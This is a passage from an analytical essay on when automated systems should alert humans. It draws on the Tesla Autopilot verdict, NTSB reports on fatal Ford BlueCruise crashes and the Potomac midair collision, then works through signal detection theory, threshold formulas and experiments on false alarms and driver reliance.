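The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the snapshot for years, and Tesla said it did not have it. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialised in extracting data from wrecked Teslas. That October he opened a copy of the Autopilot unit's memory. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the upload.

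It is unclear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted it, but the company later told the court that it had the data all along. Smith called the company "clumsy" and said it had not known it had the file. The plaintiffs' lawyers think it hid the file. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data.

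Even if Tesla's version is correct, the snapshot did not serve the purpose of a log, because the police investigated a death without it although Tesla had received it within moments of the crash. Greentheonly told the reporters that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract such a file from a newer car.

### What the verdict decided

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. The resulting judgment against Tesla was more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, 2025). In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. The Daily Record reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

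The plaintiffs argued to the jury that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers better, and made the car respond to hazards outside its lane. As Tesla points out in its motion, nobody can tell which of these theories the jurors accepted, so the verdict is not a ruling that the car should have alerted McGee to the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs also claimed "failure to warn", but in product law this term refers to what a manufacturer tells customers about a product's risks. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), Bloom let the claim go to trial partly because owners might find it hard to learn about Autopilot's risks from a manual on a touchscreen. She also cited McGee's testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Tesla notes that he had never opened the manual and accepted that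 he was responsible for controlling the car. A driver can accept that responsibility and still expect the car to handle obstacles, in which case he will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the road is clear.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: stopped cars and short glances

Two fatal crashes within nine days involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes both. In San Antonio, on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, and the Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia, on 3 March, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in a work zone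 with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai's driver died, as did the driver of the broken-down Toyota he had stopped to help.

Neither Ford braked or swerved. The Philadelphia log shows that two seconds before impact, the car's combined radar and camera system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The system then reported no vehicle for about a second. It registered the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking did not activate because it required a confidence of 5.

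Even full braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed only to about 61 mph. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but nobody knows whether it sounded, because the module logs requests and not what the driver hears. The system did not withhold a useful warning, since it had no information that could have helped the driver until it was far too late.

There is no such record for San Antonio. The module that should have stored the forward detections held no data on the crash, perhaps because the collision cut its power, as Ford suggested. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested it. The NTSB treats this as a failure to detect the Honda. That is the most likely explanation, but the surviving data cannot rule out that the radar detected the Honda and the software discounted it. A driver gets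 no warning in either case, so only the log can show which one happened.

Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence at high speed and at night. It had also deliberately designed the cars' adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for any vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford feared that sudden braking for no reason would endanger the traffic behind. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph, so cruise control would not have responded even to a clear detection. This rule did not apply to the collision warning or emergency braking.

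The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Phantom braking on a motorway can kill people too, but Ford allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, and its owner's manual did not tell drivers that cruise control stops reacting to stationary vehicles once the car reaches 65 mph. This limit depends only on speed, so the car could have displayed a notice whenever it applied, without any risk of a false alarm. The FAA wants cockpits to show something similar when a crew has inhibited an alert. Drivers might have stopped noticing the notice after a week, but they would have had a chance to learn about the limit.

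### The distraction alerts that did sound

Both Fords had a camera on the steering column that monitored the driver. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car showed a message, usually with a chime. In San Antonio, the car gave these alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The driver later told Ford that he did not recall any.

The second alert came early enough for the driver to stop. The Honda was about 270 metres away on a straight, lit road, and at 75 mph he needed roughly 110 metres to react and stop. The Honda had already been in his line of sight for several seconds. He evidently looked up long enough to silence the alert, then went back to the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station.

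In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with three brief glances at the road in between. The NTSB puts the total time of these glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The car classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without ever hearing an alert. The driver's eyes would be off the road 96 percent of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres between glances.

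Glances that short do little to help a driver find an unexpected hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which only 1 percent of brief road scenes contained a hazard, and participants missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious ones. The San Antonio driver's last glance at the road, just before impact, lasted 0.2 seconds.

The Philadelphia driver defeated the camera in another way. She received one alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded her as looking at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the single image it stored, from two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone just above the steering wheel. The software measured the direction of her gaze and could not tell whether she was looking at a phone or the road behind it. Investigators also estimated her blood alcohol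 at roughly twice the legal standard for impairment.

These crashes weaken the case for gaze alerts like those Uber introduced after Tempe. In San Antonio, a chime sounded in time but did not save anyone. An alert about inattention gives a driver no reason to think that this particular moment is dangerous. If a quick glance up is enough to end the alert, people will learn to do only that. Uber's version also sent a report to a supervisor, so the employer could act on it, but private motorists have no supervisor.

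The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object between the driver and the road. That would close both loopholes. It would also produce more alerts, including some to drivers who are properly checking their mirrors or a junction, and the crashes alone aren't enough to estimate how many.

### What investigators lacked, and how Ford found out

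The Fords had several recorders. The airbag module kept five seconds of speed, braking and steering data, and federal rules govern how it does so. The gaze module kept five seconds of data from before the crash and one image. The module for forward detections kept only two seconds of data, too little to show when the vehicle ahead of the Philadelphia car had changed lanes and exposed the Hyundai.

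Ford also collected data from cars over the air. One programme logged part of the San Antonio trip, but its data ended five and a half minutes before the crash, and it captured none of the Philadelphia trip. A second programme logged the distraction alerts. None of the recorders stored the speed limit the car's system was using, which mattered in a work zone where the car was travelling 27 mph too fast. The NTSB needed help from Ford and the system's supplier, as well as a tool that is not on sale, to read the gaze data.

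Tesla received its snapshot before the police reached the scene, whereas Ford learned of its San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post the driver had written on an owners' forum. It learned of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when the NTSB called, although it already had a log of that crash. Two seconds after the crash, the car had begun placing an automatic emergency call, and a separate Ford programme collected data on such calls. Ford later gave the record of this call to investigators.

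### The Potomac, 2025: avoidance commands withheld near the ground

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The jet had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory is a voice calling "traffic, traffic", so that the crew looks for another aircraft. A resolution advisory commands a climb or a descent. On a descending aircraft, TCAS stops giving these commands at about 900 feet above the ground, because a command to descend below that height could fly the aircraft into the ground, and any abrupt manoeuvre just before landing is also dangerous.

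The jet's crew heard the traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's March 2025 preliminary report. No command followed, because the jet was already too low. At almost the same moment, an alert sounded in the control tower. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. The helicopter crew probably missed part of that instruction because they were pressing their transmit button. They said they could see the jet. The controller did not tell the jet's crew about the helicopter.

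TCAS's designers handled its limits better than Uber's did, because they suppressed only the command and kept the alert. The jet's pilots also had twenty seconds, far more than any of the drivers would have had. But they were turning towards a runway at night, and the spoken alert did not indicate where to look or what to do. They pulled up only about a second before impact.

Stored flight data contained a much earlier warning. The NTSB examined the period from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The helicopter route past the runway stayed open. The officials responsible for the route needed the alert, and they had years to respond.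 A log would have been enough for them if somebody had counted the events and passed on the total.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are very good at showing how systems work. Without the NTSB's work, hardly anyone outside Ford would know that a 0.2-second glance resets the timer, or that the Philadelphia car assigned zero confidence to its detection of the Hyundai. Such details can refute general claims. For example, anyone who says that the Fords detected the danger but withheld a warning has to account for the figure of 0.4 seconds.

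Accident reports are a poor guide to whether a designer's choice was wrong overall. If Ford's 65 mph rule has prevented a thousand cars from braking hard under an overpass, none of those events has produced a report. The same applies to every parked car outside the lane that a Tesla detected in shadow mode and passed without incident. The engineer had to write a rule for all of these detections without knowing, as a reader of the report does, which one would matter.

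Even the crashes that investigators examine are not a fair sample. Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to the US regulator between July 2021 and December 2025. Ford learned of at least 16 of them because the driver or a representative contacted the company. A crash can easily go uncounted if the driver says nothing or does not mention that the automation was on.

The Potomac investigation came closest to supplying the missing comparison. It compared the number of close encounters with some 944,000 airline flights to and from the airport, which showed how often aircraft came too close. It did not show how often a TCAS command below 900 feet would have prevented a collision or how often it would have caused one. A designer would need to know both before lowering the limit.

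## When an alert is worth its cost: the theory of warning thresholds

Engineers, doctors and weather forecasters use slightly different forms of the same short calculation to find the lowest probability of danger at which an alert is worth giving. Its inputs are how often an alert helps and how often it harms, the figures missing from the Potomac investigation.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

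Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine decides whether ambiguous evidence indicates a real threat. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| The detector responds | Hit | False alarm |
| The detector does not respond | Miss | Correct rejection |

A detector's sensitivity is its ability to tell real threats from harmless events. Its threshold is the amount of evidence it needs before it responds. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, and only higher sensitivity can improve both. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) credits signal detection theory with measuring accuracy and bias separately and applying equally to a human, a machine or the two together. Because a detector that sounds all the time never misses a threat, a manufacturer's hit rate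 means little without the false-alarm rate.

Everyday language tends to blur sensitivity and threshold. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relays a claim by two anonymous Uber sources that the company had "tuned" emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. In the theory's terms, that would be a higher threshold with the same sensitivity, which means fewer false alarms but more misses.

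### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

Suppose a car meets one emergency in every 1,000 hours of driving. Its detector catches 99 percent of emergencies and raises one false alarm an hour. Over 1,000 hours, it gives on average 0.99 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 0.1 percent of its alerts are true. Catching every emergency would hardly change that figure.

A stricter detector catches only 90 percent of emergencies but raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours with one emergency, it gives an average of 0.9 true alerts and 10 false ones, so about 8 percent of its alerts are true.

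These could be the same detector with two different thresholds. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence from a real threat and the average evidence from a harmless event, in standard deviations. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions an hour, about three a second, and each emergency involves one decision. One false alarm an hour is then an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and one per 100 hours is 1 in a million. The lenient setting gives 2.33 + 3.72 = 6.05 and the strict one 1.28 + 4.75 = 6.03. Both represent an excellent detector, yet at the lenient setting 999 alerts in 1,000 are false.

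Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare (their base rate is so low) that even when one of the sensitive alarms engineers had built, with a low false alarm rate, goes off, the probability of a collision can still be quite low. If emergencies were ten times as common, the strict detector in the example would be right 47 percent of the time. A driver can therefore have good reason to heed an alarm on a dangerous road even if the same alarm is usually false on a quiet one.

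### The threshold for an alert

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of a false alert and B the net benefit of a true one. An alert brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worth giving if

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B).

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the rule to Pauker and Kassirer and write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy person.

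Suppose an accident does 100 units of harm, an alert prevents half of the accidents it warns of, and a false alert does 1 unit of harm. Then B = 50, C = 1, and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. The lenient setting, at 0.1 percent, is far below this threshold, and the strict setting, at 8 percent, is above it.

| Setting | True alerts per 1,000 hours | False alerts per 1,000 hours | Share of alerts that are true | Net value per 1,000 hours |
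|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% | About −950 |
| Strict | 0.90 | 10 | 8% | 35 |
| Stricter still | 0.84 | 2.3 | 27% | About 40 |

The last row shows the best threshold for this detector. It is higher than the strict setting because 8 percent is an average, and the weakest events that trigger an alert at the strict setting are real only about 0.35 percent of the time. The detector does better without those alerts. A designer who knows each event's probability should apply the 2 percent rule to each event, but one who knows only that the detector responded has to use the average.

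The ratio of 50 to 1 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. The lenient setting becomes worthwhile when the ratio exceeds about 1,010. If C is a moment's annoyance and B is a fair chance of saving a life, the real ratio is probably much higher, and drivers ought to put up with a false alarm every hour. Annoyance alone is a weak reason for withholding an alert about a deadly threat. The better reasons are that false alerts may lead people to ignore later ones or to react dangerously.

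The threshold also depends on how the designer weighs harms to different people. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of disease, but the same patient bears both. In a car, the driver hears the false alarms and a pedestrian may suffer the misses. If the designer gives the driver's annoyance ten times the weight, the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 17 percent. Commercial interests can also raise the threshold. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted by Streetsblog, explains that more cautious software brakes needlessly more often, which is safer but less comfortable for passengers. Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides by the end of 2018, but pedestrians would have had no reason to accept more risk for that.

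### The cost of lost trust

The formula assumes that each alert has no effect on the next one. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, drop that assumption. They start with the usual rule in weather forecasting, which is to warn if p > C/L, where L is the loss from an unprevented disaster and C is the cost of taking precautions. This is equivalent to the rule above if precautions always work, because the net benefit B is then L − C.

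In Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, answering a cry might take six villagers away from an hour's work worth $10 each, at a total cost of $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each would cost the village $600. On these figures, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10 percent likely. Up to 90 percent of his cries might then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false alarms.

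Roulston and Smith then assume that people comply more often if the forecaster warns only when fairly sure. In their model, the share who comply is the warning threshold raised to the power λ, where a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and λ of about 0.2, the best threshold rises from 1 percent to about 30 percent if high and low probabilities are about equally common. Compliance rises from about 40 to 79 percent, and the expected cost falls by more than half.

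In the car example, the strict setting breaks even when a false alert costs 4.5 units. If the annoyance costs 1 unit, a loss of trust worth 3.5 units per false alert would cancel the benefit of the alerts. So the case for an alert can depend on the cost of lost trust, which designers rarely know. Roulston and Smith say the link between compliance and thresholds is poorly understood, and they chose their formula for convenience.

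Their results also show that a designer can gain only so much by raising the threshold. When confident forecasts are very rare and people are intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduces costs by less than 5 percent, because people respond only to near-certain warnings and the forecaster can seldom give one. Most serious road threats are rare, so designers who worry about trust may gain more from improving the detector than from raising the threshold.

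Some false alerts may reduce trust more than others. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish random alarms, which the driver cannot explain, from unnecessary alarms, where the algorithm detects a hazard but the driver disagrees that it is one. A driver who can see what triggered the alarm at least learns that the sensor works.

### Enough time to respond

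An alert prevents an accident only if the warning time exceeds the reaction time plus the time needed for the manoeuvre. For a car that has to stop before a fixed point, the condition is

t > r + v / (2a),

where t is the time to impact at the current speed, r the driver's reaction time, v the speed and a the deceleration. The last term is half the time that braking takes, because a slowing car covers less ground. For the earlier example of a car at 20 metres per second, this comes to 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 seconds if the driver brakes and 1.25 seconds if the car does.

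Designers can give drivers more time by warning earlier, but earlier alerts are more often unnecessary, as Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warning. The sensor may have made a mistake, or the hazard may disappear before the car arrives. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb, and the probability of a collision is 1 percent four seconds before a possible impact, 10 percent at 2.25 seconds and 80 percent at 1.25 seconds. With a 2 percent threshold, the system can alert the driver in time, but if the designer has raised the threshold to 20 percent to protect drivers' trust, the alert comes too late and the designer has to rely on automatic braking.

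B shrinks as time runs out, so the threshold for an alert rises towards 100 percent just as the evidence becomes strong. B may not reach zero, since a late alert can still reduce the speed of an impact. But a system designed to wait for near-certainty will often alert its supervisor too late for them to do much.

### What the supervisor would have noticed anyway

The benefit of an alert also depends on how soon the person would have discovered the problem without it. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013) calculate this for email at Microsoft in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. They estimate how much value a message loses for each minute it goes unread and how long the user will probably take to check the inbox unprompted. The net value of the alert is the loss it avoids minus the loss from interrupting what the user is doing.

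Suppose a message loses 2 units of value for each minute it goes unread, and interrupting the user does 10 units of harm. If the user would otherwise open the inbox in 15 minutes, an immediate alert saves 30 units and is worthwhile, but if they would open it in three minutes, the alert saves only 6 and should wait. The same reasoning applies to a driver, with delays measured in seconds. Someone watching the road will see a braking lorry almost as soon as the radar detects it, but someone reading a phone may not look up in time.

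The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, describes a planned collision warning that would use this idea. It could delay the alarm or make it less intrusive while the driver is attending to the car ahead, and it might suppress the sound when the driver is about to overtake into a clear lane. Suppressing the alert is justified in such cases because it would add little. But the car must correctly detect where the driver's attention is. The Ford in Philadelphia got this wrong, and a warning that relied on its reading would have come late for a driver who badly needed it.

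### The detector and the human as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, argue that an alert threshold should be set for the combined performance of the detector and its operator. In their model, the operator checks the evidence after an alert and decides whether to act, so the two form a single detection system. The best threshold for that system depends on how the person monitors, particularly on their workload. It differs from the threshold engineers usually choose, which gives the detector alone the best balance of hits and false alarms.

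For example, suppose an operator has time to check 300 alerts per 1,000 hours and always judges correctly after checking. The lenient setting produces about 1,000 alerts in that time, so the operator can check only three in ten, and the operator and detector together catch about 30 percent of emergencies. At the strict setting the operator can check every alert, and together they catch 90 percent. The lenient setting is better for an operator with nothing else to do, because checking all of its alerts catches 99 percent.

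A human and an alarm also work better together when they have different information. Sorkin and Woods treat them as two noisy and partly correlated channels. *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (1997) reports an experiment in which the combined system was less sensitive the more the human's information overlapped with the alarm's. By this reasoning, a radar that detects a person in the dark should help a driver more than a camera that detects only what the driver can see.

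Operators should also adjust their own thresholds to the detector's output. They should need less evidence of their own to act after an alert, and more when there is no alert. Earlier research described in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) suggests that people adjust in the right direction but by too little.

This is another reason for designers to be careful about suppressing alerts. If a detector catches 99 percent of emergencies and always alerts, the probability of an emergency is about a hundred times lower when the supervisor hears nothing, and the supervisor can reasonably relax a little. If the system suppresses some of those alerts, silence is much weaker evidence of safety than the supervisor thinks. Even a correct decision to suppress a single alert can therefore do harm if the supervisor does not know the rule behind it.

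### Likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm grades each alert by the detector's confidence, so the system doesn't have to choose between a full alert and none. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this with people who performed a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a signal. A simulated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The researchers found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that grading the alarm could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

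Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that people who are told how likely an alarm is to be true may respond to fewer alarms overall but are more likely to respond to the true ones. The advantage was clearest when they were busy. A designer would want this result, although alarms with likelihood information would look worse on a simple count of responses.

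Roulston and Smith favour giving probabilities for a different reason. A forecaster who says only "warning" or "no warning" makes a hidden assumption about every user's costs and patience. A probability lets a farmer and a hospital choose different thresholds. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people made better, though still not optimal, decisions when given numerical risks instead of a single best guess. They also note that people have a limited ability to process such numbers. A driver with two seconds left has no time to compare percentages, so a car could probably use at most two or three clearly different signals.

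Grading alerts does not make weak evidence worth a warning either. If the car in the example gave a loud tone for detections that passed the strict setting and a soft tone for those that passed only the lenient one, the loud tone would be right 8 percent of the time. The soft tone would sound 990 times per 1,000 hours, and only about one in 11,000 soft tones would be right. That is too many false alarms to impose on a driver, so the car should only log those weaker detections.

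The three categories of cockpit alert indicate how urgently pilots should respond, whereas a likelihood alarm indicates how likely the problem is to be real. A possible engine fire, for example, can be very urgent even when it is quite uncertain.

### If a system withholds action so that a person can act

The simplest argument for an alert in a case like Tempe is that the designer planned for a person to intervene. When the system detects a threat, it withholds its response partly for that reason. A person who is not already watching can intervene only after learning of the threat, so the system should alert them.

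The threshold formula supports this argument. Suppose needless emergency braking does 20 units of harm, because another car may run into the back, and justified braking has a net benefit of 80. The car should then brake when the probability of a real threat is at least 20 / (20 + 80) = 20 percent. With the alert threshold at 2 percent, the car should alert the driver but not brake when the probability is between 2 and 20 percent. An alert is most useful in this range because the evidence is too uncertain for the car to brake by itself.

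Medicine has a similar middle band. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order a test between them. An alert can work like a test because it makes a person look at the road and decide whether the danger is real. Uber's test car ran its own check in that situation but did not alert the driver.

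In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green criticises the car for waiting until 0.2 seconds before impact to give an alert, and also for giving none at five seconds, when it could not identify the object ahead. The earlier alert would have left plenty of time. But the software had not yet predicted a collision, and a car that sounded a tone for every object it could not classify might do so on every street. Without knowing how often such objects turn out to be in the way, we can't tell whether p would have passed even a low threshold. Green also relies on the principle that a Level 3 car gives its user a timely takeover request, but the duties of Uber's operators were closer to Level 2.

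The first reply to the basic argument is that an alert inherits the detector's false alarms. If the software wrongly begins to brake ten times an hour, replacing the braking with a tone produces ten false tones an hour. This reply holds if the share of detections that are real threats is below the alert threshold, as it is at the lenient setting, but not if the share is between the alert threshold and the braking threshold, because a false tone does less harm than a false stop. The designer has to measure the share to know which case applies, and the NTSB's technical report on Tempe does not include it. The reply is also weaker for test cars than for cars on sale, because an employer can pay, train and rotate test drivers to cope with false tones, but a private owner will try to turn the alert off.

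Another objection is that a startled driver may swerve. False alerts matter most here because they outnumber true ones. At the strict setting, the alerts would stop being worthwhile if more than about one false alert in 29 led to a crash as bad as the one the system was meant to prevent. That rate would be extraordinary on an open road, but perhaps not on a narrow one with oncoming lorries. The objection is strongest when the car is about to deal with the threat itself, because the driver's reaction can spoil a good manoeuvre. It is much weaker when the car has withheld its response.

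A person who takes over can cause damage. The NTSB's list of earlier incidents with Uber's test cars includes one in which an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. That may still have been better than a head-on collision, and the report does not mention an alert. The incident hardly shows that the operator should have been left uninformed.

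The most serious reply is that the alert may come too late. This is right whenever the time condition fails, and largely right for the alert that Uber's car could have given when action suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact. But it also undermines the reason for waiting, because if a person who hears a tone can't act in time, a person who hears nothing and is looking elsewhere has even less chance. The designer can then no longer count that person as a safeguard and has to justify the delay by the value of the software's own check.

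Horvitz and colleagues' calculation implies that an alert adds little for a driver who has already seen the danger. A design that depends on the driver seeing the danger has to ensure that the driver is watching. If it doesn't, as in Tempe, and there is enough time to respond, the case for an alert is hard to rebut.

### Why logging needs much less evidence

The same formula applies to a log. A false entry takes up some storage and perhaps a moment of an engineer's time, but it does not startle a driver or lead anyone to ignore the next alert. Suppose a false entry does 0.001 units of harm and a true one does 5 units of good, because it helps engineers fix a fault. The threshold is then 0.001 / 5.001, or about 0.02 percent, roughly a hundredth of the threshold for an alert. The lenient setting's detections are real 0.1 percent of the time, about five times this threshold, so they are worth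 logging.

A log also doesn't have to be read within seconds, so the time condition doesn't apply. An engineer can read many entries in one sitting. Horvitz and colleagues note that the values of several messages add up, while reading them together may interrupt the user only once.

If false entries are worth more to engineers than they cost to store and read, C is negative and the system should log every detection, however doubtful. Privacy concerns can raise the threshold again, especially if the log contains video of the driver or passers-by. A shortage of reviewers can also raise it, because an unread entry has little value until there is an accident.

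The low threshold for logging is no argument against an alert. A log entry usually helps only with later events, so the benefit of preventing the present accident counts only when deciding whether to alert or act automatically. But a designer who logs suppressed detections can later check how many were real and replace a guess about p with a measured rate. After a few thousand hours of logging, the designer can use that rate to support a concern about false alarms.

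## Experiments on false alarms, missed alarms and taking over control

The threshold formula counts an alert as useful if the person who hears it responds. In practice, how readily people respond depends on how the alarm has performed so far, and they also adjust what they do while it is silent. Researchers have measured both reactions in experiments with students at computer screens and drivers in simulators and on test tracks.

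### The cry wolf effect

In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, then cancelled the threat. When he repeated the warning, it frightened them less. Later researchers have mostly measured actions instead of fear, and they use "cry wolf effect" to mean responding to an alarm more slowly, or not at all, after earlier alarms have proved false.

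Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students do a task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About nine in ten students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually a poor strategy. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person cannot check them, and both kinds of error are equally bad, then responding to every alarm is correct 75 percent of the time. Responding to a random 75 percent of alarms is correct only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent of the time.

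In the earlier example of a rare threat, 8 percent of the alerts at the strict setting were true, and the alerts had a net value of 35 units per 1,000 hours. If drivers responded to only 8 percent of the true alerts and the false ones annoyed them as much as before, the net value would fall to about −6, so the alerts would no longer be worth giving.

Drivers probably don't behave that badly, because they can check most collision warnings by looking at the road. Evidence from air traffic control also suggests that the cry wolf effect is not inevitable. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined several hundred real alerts about aircraft on converging paths. Nearly half were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore alerts. Controllers are trained and have a radar display, so they can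 judge for themselves whether an alert is real.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways people depend on an alarm, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from that action as long as there is no alert. A driver who brakes when the alarm sounds is complying with it, and one who reads a message because the alarm is silent is relying on it.

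In theory, false alarms should affect only how people respond when an alarm sounds, and missed dangers should affect only how much they check for themselves when it is silent. If an alarm is often false but never misses a danger, people should hesitate when it sounds and relax completely when it doesn't. If it misses many dangers but is never false, they should respond to it at once and otherwise keep checking for themselves.

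Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report they published as a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target on the upper half of a screen, and had to press a key when a gauge on the lower half left its safe range. Noticing this took some mental arithmetic. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 scored trials, each of which lasted 30 seconds.

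One group of students worked without help. For the others, a synthesised voice reported failures. The researchers told these students whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. Each faulty aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 percent.

| Aid | Alarms in 80 trials | Participants' sensitivity (d′) | Time to report a failure | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
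| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s | About 130 |
| Perfect | 40 true | 3.20 | 0.42 s | About 100 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 true, 32 false | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 243 |
| Prone to misses | 8 true, 32 failures missed | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 182 |

(The report's text gives the first two tracking errors the other way round, but it also says that the perfect aid appeared to improve tracking, so the figures seem to have changed places.)

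False alarms reduced compliance. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the aid that was prone to false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds with a perfect aid. They still reported 93 percent of the failures that the error-prone aid correctly announced, so they were probably checking the gauge before responding. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 26 metres in the extra 1.3 seconds. A driver's delay might be shorter, because the researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read.

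Misses did not reduce compliance. When the aid that was prone to misses did speak, students responded in 0.37 seconds.

Surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But their tracking suffered even in trials without an alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The voice interrupted this group 72 times, far more often than any other group. People also notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss. They may also come to regard the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing between its alarms and its silence.

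Other experiments had similar results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of pilots who flew simulated drones with aids that were 60 percent reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues, the pilots whose aid gave many false alarms looked more at the gauges it monitored and less at their other tasks. Meyer and colleagues also found that reliance depended partly on how often alerts were false, while compliance did not depend on misses.

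### Whether false alarms really do more harm than misses

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harmed overall performance more than misses. This is a fair conclusion from their experiment, where failing to report a bad gauge was only slightly worse for a participant than making a false report. It does not apply directly to cars, because the comparison depends on the consequences of each error. A design with worse average performance may still be preferable if it prevents a few deaths.

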